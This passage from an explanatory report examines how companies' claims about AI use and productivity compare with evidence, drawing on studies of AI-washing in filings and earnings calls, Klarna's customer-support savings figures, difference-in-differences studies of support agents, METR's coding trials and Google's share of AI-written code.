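The operational share is 13.6%, higher than the model's 9%. In the real data, the correction removed about 590 passages and added about 1,886, raising the count from 3,049 to 4,345 and the share from 11.6% to 16.5% (95% confidence interval 14.0% to 19.0%).

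The annotations alone give the same answer in the example. The first batch contains 12 operational passages, and the random samples represent another 64 and 60, for a total of 136. The model's labels cancel out because the annotator sampled separately from each label, and they cancel out of Karasan's main results for the same reason. Karasan also used the audited passages to refine the model's instructions, which probably inflates the model's measured accuracy. Any inflation would affect the estimates for single years, but not the overall share or the comparison between periods.

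The results depend heavily on the annotations. The random sample included only 350 of the 22,703 remaining passages that the model never labelled operational, so each one stands for about 65. Changing the verdict on four of them would typically move the overall share by a percentage point. Karasan had no independent second annotator, so the study can't show how often two people would disagree. An alternative set of corrected labels for 300 passages gave a share of 15.7%, but it was another version of the same work rather than an independent check. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not annotator error.

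### Dilution and displacement

Karasan compared the six years to 2022 with the three years after.

| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3-fold |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3-fold |
| Operational share | 25.76% | 13.45% | −12.31 points |

About 89% of the increase in AI passages did not describe current use. Karasan found that the share of passages describing current use fell even though their number rose, and calls this dilution. For example, a company might go from ten AI passages a year, four of them about current use, to 40, with six about current use. If only two of the 40 were about current use, other talk would have replaced reports of use, which would be displacement. Someone who looked only at the total number of AI passages would overstate the growth in reported use, and someone who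 looked only at the share would think reported use had shrunk.

Companies discussed AI more before they reported using it more. In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while operational passages, those describing AI in use, stayed at about nine. Operational passages then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Companies may have discussed AI first and adopted it later, although Karasan did not test for a delay. The operational share stopped falling and stayed between 12% and 14% from 2023 to 2025.

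The growth in AI talk was in the category that Karasan labels general or uncertain, which rose from 66% of AI passages in the earlier period to 81% in the later one. Plans went from about 7% to 6%, and pilots were rare in both periods. The general or uncertain category includes empty enthusiasm, warnings about AI's risks, and a chipmaker's remarks about demand from AI customers. Karasan did not estimate how much of each it contains. The fall in the operational share is therefore not a measure of AI-washing, since a company that adds two pages of honest warnings also lowers its own share.

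The fall does not come from a change in which industries or types of filing mention AI. Within the same sector and filing type, the fall was 13.4 points, and in annual reports alone it was 11.3. Dropping newer terms such as "generative AI" from the search made almost no difference.

A keyword search misses AI that a company describes in other words, such as "automated underwriting", and AI that it never mentions. It also counts the same system each time a company repeats the passage. The number of passages therefore doesn't measure how many companies use AI. Karasan's closest figure is the number of companies with at least one passage that the model labelled operational, which rose from about 66 a year to 124. Roughly 460 companies in the data filed an annual report each year. The number of companies that reported using AI could be higher, given how many operational passages the model missed.

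### Earnings calls look ahead

Managers can speak more freely on earnings calls than in filings. In *AI and Productivity* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis searched about 490,000 call transcripts from 5,198 US companies, covering 2000 to 2025, for sentences with words such as "efficiency". A language model then recorded whether each sentence was about AI, whether it described productivity as rising or falling, and whether it referred to the past, present or future. This left about 911,000 sentences on productivity.

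AI came up in 1.5% of sentences about productivity on earnings calls in the last quarter of 2022 and in 15.6% three years later, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. About 95% of the AI-related sentences referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of the other productivity sentences. Those shares are averages over 26 years, but the same pattern appeared in 2025. If the 95% held in the last quarter of that year, fewer than 1% of all sentences about productivity described an AI gain already achieved.

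Karasan checked a model's labels against a human reader's, but the economists do not report doing so. Three-quarters seems high for ordinary talk about productivity, since managers like to announce savings they have already made. Perhaps the model mistook "we are driving efficiency" for a forecast. If it made that mistake equally often in statements that mention AI and those that don't, the difference between the two groups is more reliable than either percentage.

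Karasan's low figure for plans does not contradict this. A sentence such as "We use AI in our warehouses, and it will make us more productive" counts as current use under Karasan's rule and as a future gain under the St. Louis Fed's. Managers who talk about the future also have more legal protection than those who claim a past saving. But new technology often takes years to produce gains, so predicting them is not in itself a sign of exaggeration. The one-sided tone is a better reason for caution. About 95% of the AI-related sentences described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the others, and almost none described a fall, even though learning a new system can slow people down at first.

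### Few companies give a figure

Goldman Sachs found that 70% of S&P 500 companies discussed AI on their earnings calls for the last quarter of 2025, and 54% linked it to productivity or efficiency, according to *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Only 10% gave a figure for AI's effect on a particular use, such as writing software, and 1% gave one for its effect on earnings.

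By the second quarter of 2026, 11% of S&P 500 companies (about 55) gave a figure for a particular use of AI and 2% (about ten) gave one for its effect on earnings, according to Investing.com's *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026). Times of Oman's *US corporate AI spending accelerates, but earnings impact remains limited* (2026) also gives both percentages as shares of the whole index. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026) instead presents the 11% as a share of the 2%, which would leave about one company in the index.

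In earnings calls for late 2025, the median gain that companies reported for a particular use of AI was about 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. This is a gain in a task, not in the whole business. Companies also choose which results to announce and have little reason to mention failed trials, so the typical gain is probably below 30%.

In the second quarter of 2026, median earnings rose 17% at companies that quantified productivity gains from AI and 14% at those that did not, PYMNTS reports. Goldman's strategists called the difference small and statistically insignificant. With only about 55 companies in one group, the comparison could easily miss a modest real effect. Even a larger difference would not have proved that AI raised earnings, because well-run companies may both earn more and be more likely to measure their productivity gains.

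Spending figures suggest that it may be too early to expect AI to have a large effect on profit at most companies. The median company in the Ramp AI Index, which tracks what businesses pay for AI, spent $12 per employee in July 2026, up from $5 in January. Even at the July rate, that is less than $150 per employee a year. The top tenth of companies spent $650 or more per employee in July, so an effect on earnings should be easier to find among them.

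### Comparing words with deeds

To test whether companies act on what they say, researchers compare talk with something that costs money, such as hiring or investment. Karasan cites the working paper by Li as an example of this approach. Li calls the two sides "AI talk" and "AI walk" and defines them as follows:

AI talk = 100 × (uses of AI terms, weighted by closeness to "AI") / (all words in the managers' presentation)

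AI walk = 100 × (AI-related jobs) / (all jobs with a description, in the previous quarter)

For each year, Li trained a program on call transcripts to find the 100 terms that managers used in the ways most similar to "AI". Li then used ChatGPT to pick out the passages about current, in-house AI work that needed skilled staff. If Calder's managers spoke 5,000 words and used "machine learning" five times, and the term's closeness to "AI" was 0.8, their talk score would be 0.08. Two AI engineers among 400 employees would give a walk score of 0.5. In Li's data, the average talk score was about 0.009 and the average walk score about 0.39.

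Li used these two scores to find that companies do not go on to hire more AI staff after talking more about AI. The test used talk from each of the previous eight quarters. The staffing score seems to capture real work, because companies whose score rose went on to file more AI patents. Companies that increased their AI talk filed slightly fewer.

The link between talk and staffing seems to have weakened. Before 2019, companies that talked more about AI went on to employ more AI staff, but not later. The earlier result rests on at most two years of staffing data, because the test uses the previous eight quarters of talk and the data begin in 2016. In a newer version of the study, Li measured talk about planned in-house AI instead of current work, and again found that it did not predict staffing. Li also counted 246 cases up to mid-2022 in which a company talked about such plans and then hired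 no AI staff for two years.

### When the company bought its AI

A company can talk about AI more than it hires for it without misleading anyone. Calder truthfully says that its clerks prepare seven in ten declarations with AI, but its walk score is zero because it bought its invoice reader from a supplier and employs no AI engineers. Li tried to avoid this problem by discarding passages in which managers mentioned outsourcing or an outside partner. But a manager who says "we are investing in AI to process claims" may not mention who built the system.

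Companies can now get capable AI by subscription. If many switched from building AI to buying it, the link between AI talk and AI staff would weaken even if every manager told the truth. That could explain part of the change after 2019. It is a less convincing explanation for another of Li's findings, that companies talked much more about AI on calls within a week of selling new shares but did not add AI staff to match. Companies have no obvious reason to concentrate their software purchases in those weeks, though some may have been raising money to pay for AI.

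Other measures of what companies do also have gaps. Patents record inventions, so they miss companies that use AI without inventing anything. Soto (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, notes that patent counts and capital spending often reflect only the outcomes of AI initiatives and so may miss the early stages.

Investment figures mainly capture the biggest spenders. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Huiyu Li, 2026) found that growth in capital spending and research budgets at listed US companies came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. Much of that money went into AI infrastructure. An ordinary company's spending may not rise at all when it adopts AI. Goldman's survey of technology spending found that about two-thirds of companies pay for AI out of existing budgets, most often those for software and staff.

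Some companies may understate their AI to keep it from competitors, which *Caught up in the AI rat race* calls "hushing". The study measures washing and hushing by sorting companies into ten equal groups by how much AI investment they disclose, then comparing each company's position with its rank for actual investment. Because the measure uses ranks, it would not detect any increase in exaggeration if every company doubled its claims. Even if all companies were honest, some would still rank higher for disclosure than for investment because they write longer reports.

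### Automated detectors

Software that flags AI-washing learns from examples, and someone has to decide which of them are real. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) trained a detector on 88,412 company-quarters from 4,892 companies listed in mainland China. The detector compares claims in the text of disclosures with images, video and records such as patents and job advertisements. Its F1 score is 0.882 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that the detector finds.

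Wen and Guo first used a rule to select 21,847 company-quarters in which a company was in the top 25% of its industry for AI talk and the bottom 25% for AI investment. Six experts, including two former officials of China's securities regulator, then reviewed 6,000 of these and 2,000 other cases, and agreed well with each other. But the rule was already based on the assumption that AI-washing looks like a gap between talk and investment. The detector's inputs also include patents, hiring and research spending, so it may score well partly by relearning the rule.

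Wen and Guo also checked the labels against 1,247 company-quarters in which the regulator had found violations in AI disclosures. The labels marked 91.3% of these as washing, and 87.6% of the cases labelled as washing were confirmed violations. Those percentages imply that the comparison included only about 1,300 cases labelled as washing, a small fraction of the 21,847 candidates, so the check is weak evidence about the rest. Regulators investigate few companies, and a company without a violation on record may be honest or may have escaped notice.

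If AI-washing is uncommon, even an accurate detector would flag many honest companies. Suppose 50 companies in 1,000 overstate their AI, and a detector catches 45 of them but also flags 5% of the other 950. It would flag about 93 companies, including about 48 that had not overstated their AI. The detector may also be less accurate for companies unlike those used to build it. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* describes a finer text measure that beat a simple keyword count on the companies used to build it, but predicted no better than the count for other companies.

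A detector is more useful for deciding which companies to question. In a trial with 14 regulatory analysts, Wen and Guo found that a detector's reports cut the time to review a case by 43%. A detector might well flag Calder because it talks about AI but employs nobody to build it. The supplier's invoices and the system's logs would then show that Calder's clerks do use AI.

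## Customer support: Klarna's claims and a study with a comparison group

Companies that put a figure on AI's benefits usually do so for customer support or software development. Support work is easy to measure because every query leaves a record of when it began and ended, and often of how the customer rated it. Klarna, a Swedish lender best known for letting online shoppers pay later, has published figures on its AI support since February 2024, but none included a comparison group. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used a comparison group to study an AI tool for support agents at a different company.

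### The work of 700 agents

Klarna's assistant runs on OpenAI's models and answers customers by chat. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprints the company's announcement from after the first month. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's support chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen 25%, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year, according to Fortune (2024).

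Klarna counted conversations and had to assume how many a person would handle to convert them into agents, but the announcement did not give that number. Assuming an agent works 160 hours a month, the assistant did the work of about 2,600 people if each chat would have taken 11 minutes of an agent's time, or about 480 if each would have taken two. Klarna's figure of 700 agents implies just under three minutes per chat. That may be right, since agents often handle several chats at once and the 11 minutes may include waiting, but outsiders can't check it.

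The comparison of two minutes with 11 is also flawed because the assistant probably finished the easy queries, such as when a refund will arrive, and passed disputed payments to people. Its average would then be shorter even if a person could answer the same easy queries just as fast. Other chats are short because the customer gives up. The fall in repeat inquiries is evidence against that, though it could also reflect a change in what customers were asking about.

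Most of Klarna's support agents worked for outside firms. Using fewer of them would reduce Klarna's bills without changing its own headcount, so readers can't use the number of Klarna employees to check the 700 figure or any saving from it.

### A saving of $39 million, compared with what?

In March 2025 Klarna published the prospectus for its US share offering. American Banker's *Klarna files for long-awaited U.S. IPO* (2025) reported that the assistant was doing the work of 800 people and had saved more than $39 million in the past year. That is close to the $40 million forecast, but the profit figures cannot confirm the saving. Klarna went from a net loss of $244 million in 2023 to a net profit of $21 million in 2024, and much of that change came from a $171 million gain on the sale of its checkout business.

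The cost of customer service and operations is a closer test. Wayt (2024), in *Klarna's AI Savings*, noted that this cost fell 14% in the first nine months of 2024 while revenue rose 23%, and took Klarna's figures as some evidence that AI was making a difference. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter on financial technology, looked one year further back in the prospectus. The cost fell more before the assistant launched, from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, than it did in 2024, when it fell to $203 million.

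How much the assistant saved depends on what 2024 would have cost without it.

| Assumption about 2024 without the assistant | Cost | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall by another $47 million | $193 million | −$10 million |
| Costs stay at the 2023 level | $240 million | $37 million |
| Costs rise 23%, in line with revenue | $295 million | $92 million |

Klarna's $39 million is close to the middle row, though the company may have calculated it differently, for instance by multiplying 800 agents by what a contractor charges. The first row probably underestimates the savings, because the easiest cuts tend to come first, and the third probably overestimates them, because revenue can grow without customers asking more questions. The cost line also includes work other than answering queries, and it is unclear whether Klarna subtracted what it pays to run the assistant.

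Klarna's own workforce also shrank, by 21% in 2023 and another 21% in 2024, to 3,422 people, according to Banking Dive (2025). In its prospectus, Klarna attributed this to a decision to cut headcount and "drive operational efficiency by leveraging AI". Klarna had largely stopped hiring and did not replace people who left, which reduces headcount whether or not AI takes over their work.

### Hiring people again

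By September 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, thought the company had gone too far in using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and products. "We probably over indexed a little bit on that," he said in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), adding that Klarna had spent six months correcting course. It was hiring again, with over two dozen openings on its jobs page. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the company planned to offer human support as a "VIP" service and tested a scheme in which agents, some of them Klarna customers, log in when demand is high.

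Two dozen vacancies are few compared with the roughly 2,000 jobs Klarna had shed in two years, and the assistant's reported workload kept growing, so this is weaker evidence that the assistant failed than many people thought. The admission is more damaging to the claim about quality, because the average satisfaction score can match that of human agents even if a minority of customers with serious problems could not reach a person. Klarna's savings figures did not include the cost of failing those customers, or of any customers it may have lost.

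### A growing business with growing costs

On its earnings call in November 2025, Klarna (2025) said the assistant was doing about 853 full-time jobs, with "a saving of 60 million". Dividing each claimed gain by the number of jobs gives inconsistent results across the three announcements.

| Announced | Jobs | Claimed gain | Gain per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 | $40 million more profit, forecast for 2024 | $57,000 |
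| March 2025 | 800 | Over $39 million saved in the past year | $49,000 |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million saved, period not stated | $70,000 |

Between the second and third announcements, the number of jobs rose 7% and the saving rose by about half. Agents' pay probably didn't rise enough in eight months to explain the difference. Perhaps the $60 million covers more than a year, or Klarna changed how it calculates the saving.

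Klarna's customer service and operations cost $53 million in the quarter it was reporting on, up from $44 million a year earlier, according to the results Klarna (2025) published that day. The increase doesn't rule out a saving, since revenue grew 28% and costs might have risen more without AI. But a reader who heard "a saving of 60 million" would probably not guess that these costs had gone up.

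Klarna also quotes revenue per employee, which was $1.24 million at the end of 2025, 3.6 times the 2022 figure (Klarna, 2026), and $1.4 million by the following spring (City AM, *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*). The ratio leaves out contractors, rises whenever Klarna lends more, and doesn't measure savings. On the November call, Siemiatkowski said headcount had shrunk by about 47% while average pay had risen from $126,000 to $232,000, because Klarna had promised to share its efficiency gains with staff. If both figures cover the same period, Klarna's total pay bill fell by only about 2%.

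Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, 14% more than a year before (Klarna, 2026). Revenue had grown 27% and the number of active customers 8%, so support cost about 10% less per dollar of revenue but about 5% more per customer. Managers could truthfully quote either figure. The press release did not update the number of jobs or the saving. Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?* says the assistant does the work of 1,000 agents but does not explain how Klarna arrived at that number.

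Klarna's profit is of little help in judging how much the assistant saved. Klarna (2026) reported a net loss of $65 million for the third quarter of 2026, $30 million smaller than a year earlier. But a lender's profit moves with the money it sets aside for bad loans, and in the third quarter of 2025 alone Klarna set aside $91 million upfront, more than the total saving it claimed from the assistant.

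### Comparing agents with colleagues who were still waiting

Klarna's assistant was live in 23 markets within its first month, which left few customers without it for comparison. The company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, a large seller of business software, introduced its AI tool more slowly. Its agents, mostly in the Philippines, help small firms with technical problems by chat. The tool read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents needed training before they could use the tool, so the company rolled it out in batches, mainly between late 2020 and early 2021. The study covers about three million chats by over 5,000 agents, of whom roughly 1,600 received the tool.

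The main measure was issues resolved per hour. Suppose agents with the tool go from 2.0 cases an hour to 2.6. A company that looked only at them would announce a gain of 30%. But agents still waiting for the tool went from 2.0 to 2.3 over the same months, perhaps because the software had fewer faults or the help pages improved. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

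Effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁) = (2.6 − 2.0) − (2.3 − 2.0) = 0.3

T is the group of agents who got the tool, and C is the group still waiting for it; 1 is before the rollout and 2 is after. The tool added 0.3 cases an hour, not 0.6. The groups need not start at the same level. The result would be the same if the waiting agents had gone from 1.5 to 1.8 cases an hour.

The calculation assumes parallel trends: without the tool, both groups would have improved by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this after the rollout, but they can check whether the groups were moving together before it. If the first group had already been gaining 0.1 a month on the other, part of the 0.3 would be a continuation of that trend. The check has limits. If a manager gives the tool to agents who have just had an unusually bad month, those agents would probably recover anyway, and the recovery would look like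 an effect of the tool. And if a manager starts sending the simplest queries to the team with the tool on the day it is introduced, no earlier data could reveal the resulting error.

Agents also affect each other. If those still waiting for the tool copy good answers from colleagues who have it, the comparison group improves because of AI and the estimate is too small. If copying accounted for 0.1 of the comparison group's 0.3 improvement, the tool's true effect would be 0.4. The estimate is too large if agents with the tool take the easy cases and leave the hard ones to everyone else. Such spillovers are less of a problem when whole offices get the tool at different times and each office has its own queue.

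### When the tool arrives in stages

A staggered rollout gives researchers several comparisons instead of one, but for years economists commonly analysed such data with a regression that can produce badly wrong estimates. The regression accounts for average differences between teams and between months, then estimates a single effect for the tool.

Suppose the tool adds 0.2 cases an hour in a team's first month with it and 0.6 in its second, as agents learn to use it, and nothing else changes. The early team gets it in month 2 and the late team in month 3.

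| Cases per hour | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Late team | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

From month 1 to month 2, the early team gains 0.2 and the late team gains nothing, so the estimate of 0.2 is correct. From month 2 to month 3, the regression uses the early team as the comparison group for the late team. The late team gains 0.2, but the early team gains 0.4 because it is still learning, so the tool appears to reduce output by 0.2. The regression averages the two estimates and reports an effect of zero, even though the tool helped both teams in every month they had it.

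Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed how the ordinary regression mixes good and bad comparisons in this way. The fix is to compare each batch only with agents who do not yet have the tool, estimate the effect separately for each batch and each month since that batch got the tool, and then average those estimates. This requires some agents who are still waiting for the tool. In the table, every agent has it by month 3, so the data are not enough to estimate its effect in that month.

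Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a corrected method of this kind, developed by Sun and Abraham (2021), and compared agents who had the tool with thousands who did not. They found no sign that the groups' output was already diverging before the tool was introduced. Agents' output rose in their first month with the tool, rose a little more in the second and then held steady.

### What the agents gained

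The first estimate was a gain of 0.47 cases an hour. It fell to 0.30 when the researchers compared agents with their own earlier performance and adjusted for months on the job, because new agents improve quickly with or without AI. That was a 15% gain over the roughly two cases an hour agents had been resolving. The 2023 working paper reported 14%, which reviews such as *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quote.

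New and less skilled agents gained far more, 34% in the working paper. The most skilled and experienced agents gained little speed, and their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as agents with six months' experience and no tool. This is probably because the tool was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents, so its suggestions gave beginners those agents' methods. Some of the gain lasted when the software went down, which suggests that agents had learned from the suggestions rather than just pasting them in.

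On average, service did not get worse as agents worked faster. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, notes that fewer agents quit.

The tool used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and reached agents about two years before ChatGPT launched. Today's models are far more capable, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to what a support desk would gain now. We also can't use it to check Klarna's figures, because the tool helped people answer customers, while Klarna's assistant answers most of them alone.

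### From cases per hour to profit

The study measured output per agent, but a company's profit could rise by much less, or not at all. Suppose a support desk has 100 agents who each cost $30,000 a year, and the number of queries stays the same. If agents work 15% faster, 87 can do the work of 100. If the company keeps all 100, it saves nothing, though customers may get quicker answers. If it employs 13 fewer, it saves $390,000 in pay. Licences at $2,000 for each remaining agent cost $174,000, which leaves a net saving of $216,000, or 7% of the original $3 million, before training and set-up.

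When an outsourcing firm employs the agents, its contract with the client determines who keeps the savings. A client that pays by the hour saves as soon as the work gets faster, but one that pays a fixed price per case may have to wait until the contract comes up for renewal. Beginners also gain more than experienced agents, so a support desk that loses half its staff each year has more to gain than one with mostly experienced agents. That difference may not last if AI takes over the simple queries that beginners used to learn on.

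### Experiments that measure ratings and sales

Assigning a tool at random avoids the need to assume parallel trends. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform, in which an AI assistant diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions to support agents. Agents with the assistant replied faster. Ratings rose most for the agents customers had rated worst beforehand, as at the software company, but fell for those rated best.

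A company in that position could truthfully announce faster replies, or higher ratings for its weakest agents, and leave out the other results. The study advises managers to look at speed, ratings and repeat contacts together. It could not determine how much agents should rely on the assistant, because they chose when to use it, and heavy users may differ from other agents.

The best evidence on revenue comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports randomised experiments at a large online retailer. The retailer added generative AI to seven parts of its service, including search and product descriptions, in 2023 and 2024. The effect on sales ranged from zero to 16.3%. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, and gains were generally larger where AI added more to what the retailer already had. Together, the four uses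 that raised sales added about $5 in value per customer a year.

The retailer kept prices and other inputs the same for both groups, so a price rise or a busy season cannot explain the difference. The gain is in sales, and the retailer still has to pay for the goods and the AI out of it. When an experiment improves the pages of only some products, shoppers may also switch to those products from the others. The retailer's total sales then rise by less than the difference between the two groups.

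### Records that would make Klarna's claim checkable

Besides the costs and query logs that any claim about support savings needs, Klarna would have to keep:

- the date on which each market or group of customers got the assistant, and why they got it in that order
- several months of results from before the launch, broken down in the same way
- the number of chats that customers abandoned, by type of query
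- the hours that outside support firms worked, alongside those of Klarna's own staff
- the formula that turns conversations into full-time agents, with a note of any change to it
- a dated list of other changes that affect support, such as hiring freezes, new products and new refund rules

The most valuable step would be to send queries from a small, randomly chosen group of customers straight to people. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the total, so Klarna was handling about 3.45 million a month. Sending 5% of them straight to people would give Klarna about 170,000 chats a month to compare with the rest, enough to detect even small differences in cost, repeat contacts and ratings. If the assistant saves $39 million a year, a three-month comparison would cost about $500,000 in lost savings.

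The held-back customers would not be a perfect comparison, because the assistant frees human agents to answer them sooner. Comparing waiting times would therefore understate how much the assistant speeds up service. The hours agents spend on the held-back customers' queries would be a better basis for estimating the work saved, and would replace Klarna's unexplained conversion of conversations into 700 jobs with one based on measurement.

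## Software developers and finance chiefs: believed and measured gains

Software development is the other kind of work for which companies most often put a figure on AI's benefits. Many of these figures are based on people's own estimates of the time they saved. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials of AI coding tools. In the first, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had cut their time by 20%. Those tools are long out of date, and METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up. The trial still shows that self-reported gains can be wrong, and the largest surveys of company executives also rely on self-reports.

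### The 2025 trial

METR recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose real tasks from their to-do lists and split the big ones into pieces of an hour or two, which gave 246 tasks. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for that task, and the developers recorded how long it took.

Because METR randomised tasks rather than people, every developer worked both ways, and differences in skill between developers could not explain the result. Chance could still have put harder tasks in one group, so METR adjusted for the developers' forecasts:

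ln(time) = a + b × AI + c × ln(forecast)

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the forecast is of how long the task would take without it. Using logarithms expresses the effect as a percentage and keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result. A b of about 0.174 means tasks took e^0.174 − 1, or 19%, longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected it to take 76 minutes with AI. Afterwards they thought it had taken 80, but the measured time was 119. Their estimate had barely changed after months of experience, perhaps because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long the alternative would have taken. Waiting for an AI to write code may also feel like less work than writing it, even when it takes longer.

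The trial had only sixteen participants, and they knew their projects unusually well, so AI could help them less than it could help somebody new to the code. Its result is good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, but not that AI slows down programmers in general.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers, including ten from the first, completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the true effect.

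The main problem was that developers did not want to give up AI for half of their tasks, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

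Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a 10% time saving. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

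But the 67% could overstate the benefit. Without AI, the developer might never have started the two 20-hour tasks, and skipping them might have done the project little harm. Some developers told METR that AI had changed which tasks they attempted, so the time saved on those tasks may not equal the value gained.

AI agents, which work on a task for long stretches without help, also make time harder to measure. A developer may start an agent on one task and do another while waiting. If both tasks are done in the same hour, recording an hour for each makes AI look half as fast as it was. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and having some developers do all their work without AI instead of assigning each task separately. The last option would help keep hard tasks in the sample but make volunteers harder to find.

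### More code without more software

Records of developers' ordinary work avoid the recruitment problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026, from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The paper compares firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, a staggered difference-in-differences design like the one used for support agents.

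| Change after a firm adopts | Assistants that suggest code | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes to the code | +9% | +20% |
| Updates submitted for review | +5% | +23% |

All three increases for agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the increase in saved changes was. To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton counted tasks that teams had completed and put into use, as well as whole projects and features. They found small rises with both tools that could have been due to chance. For agents, they could rule out an increase of more than 12%.

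The extra code was delayed in review, where colleagues check an update before it goes live. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of updates. A French news article, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports that review times rose by 49%.

Suppose a team writes 100 updates a week and its reviewers can check 110. With AI, the programmers write 130, but the team can release only 110, a gain of 10%, and the other 20 wait for review. If updates written with AI also take 10% longer to check, the reviewers get through only 100 and the team releases no more than before, though a manager who looked only at the programmers' output would still report a gain of 30%.

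Firms might have started packing more work into each task, in which case counting tasks would understate their output. Chen and Stratton checked for this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and the average predicted time did not change. The study also assumes that firms adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their growth. Slow legal and security checks would be one such reason, but a fast-growing firm might push those checks through sooner.

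The result does not rule out a useful gain, such as 10% more finished software. The estimates are averages over whole firms, including people who never opened the tool, and the data end before the current generation of models. Firms may since have found ways to review code faster. Together, the two studies suggest that AI makes writing code quicker, but that much of this gain had not led to more finished software by early 2026.

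### The share of code written by AI

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers approve the code before Google uses it. This is a claim about use, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about effect and conclude that Google's engineers now produce four times as much.

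Suppose a programmer wrote 1,000 lines of code a month last year and finished ten features. This year AI writes 75% of the code.

| What happened | Lines by AI | Lines by the programmer | Features finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took over most of the typing | 750 | 250 | 10 |
| AI wrote longer code for the same features | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| The programmer used the time saved to build more | 1,500 | 500 | 20 |
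| Fixing AI's mistakes took up more than the time saved | 600 | 200 | 8 |

The share is the same in every row, but the number of features ranges from 8 to 20. The total number of lines is no better a measure, because the longest code produced no extra features.

Programmers also spend much of their time on other things, such as deciding what to build and finding faults. The gain in work done per hour is roughly:

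Gain = 1 / (1 − w × s + c) − 1

Here w is the share of working time that developers used to spend writing code, s is the share of that work AI takes over, and c is the time spent instructing and checking the AI, as a share of the original working time. If writing code took 30% of the time and AI now does 75% of it, the gain is 29% when instructing and checking take no time. The gain falls to 14% if they take 10% of the original time, and disappears if they take 22.5%. These figures overstate the gain if AI mostly writes the easy lines, which took people the least time.

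Companies also count AI's share of code in different ways. In a survey by Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025, EconoTimes reports. A line that a person wrote after asking AI for advice might count in Sonar's figure but not in Google's.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has looked at whether AI-written code speeds up its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. By then AI wrote most of the lab's production code, the code in live use. But about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

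The strictest automation rate, which counts only changes that no person touched, was therefore about 12%. Engineers steered the other 88%, which could mean anything from typing one sentence of instructions to rewriting most of the change.

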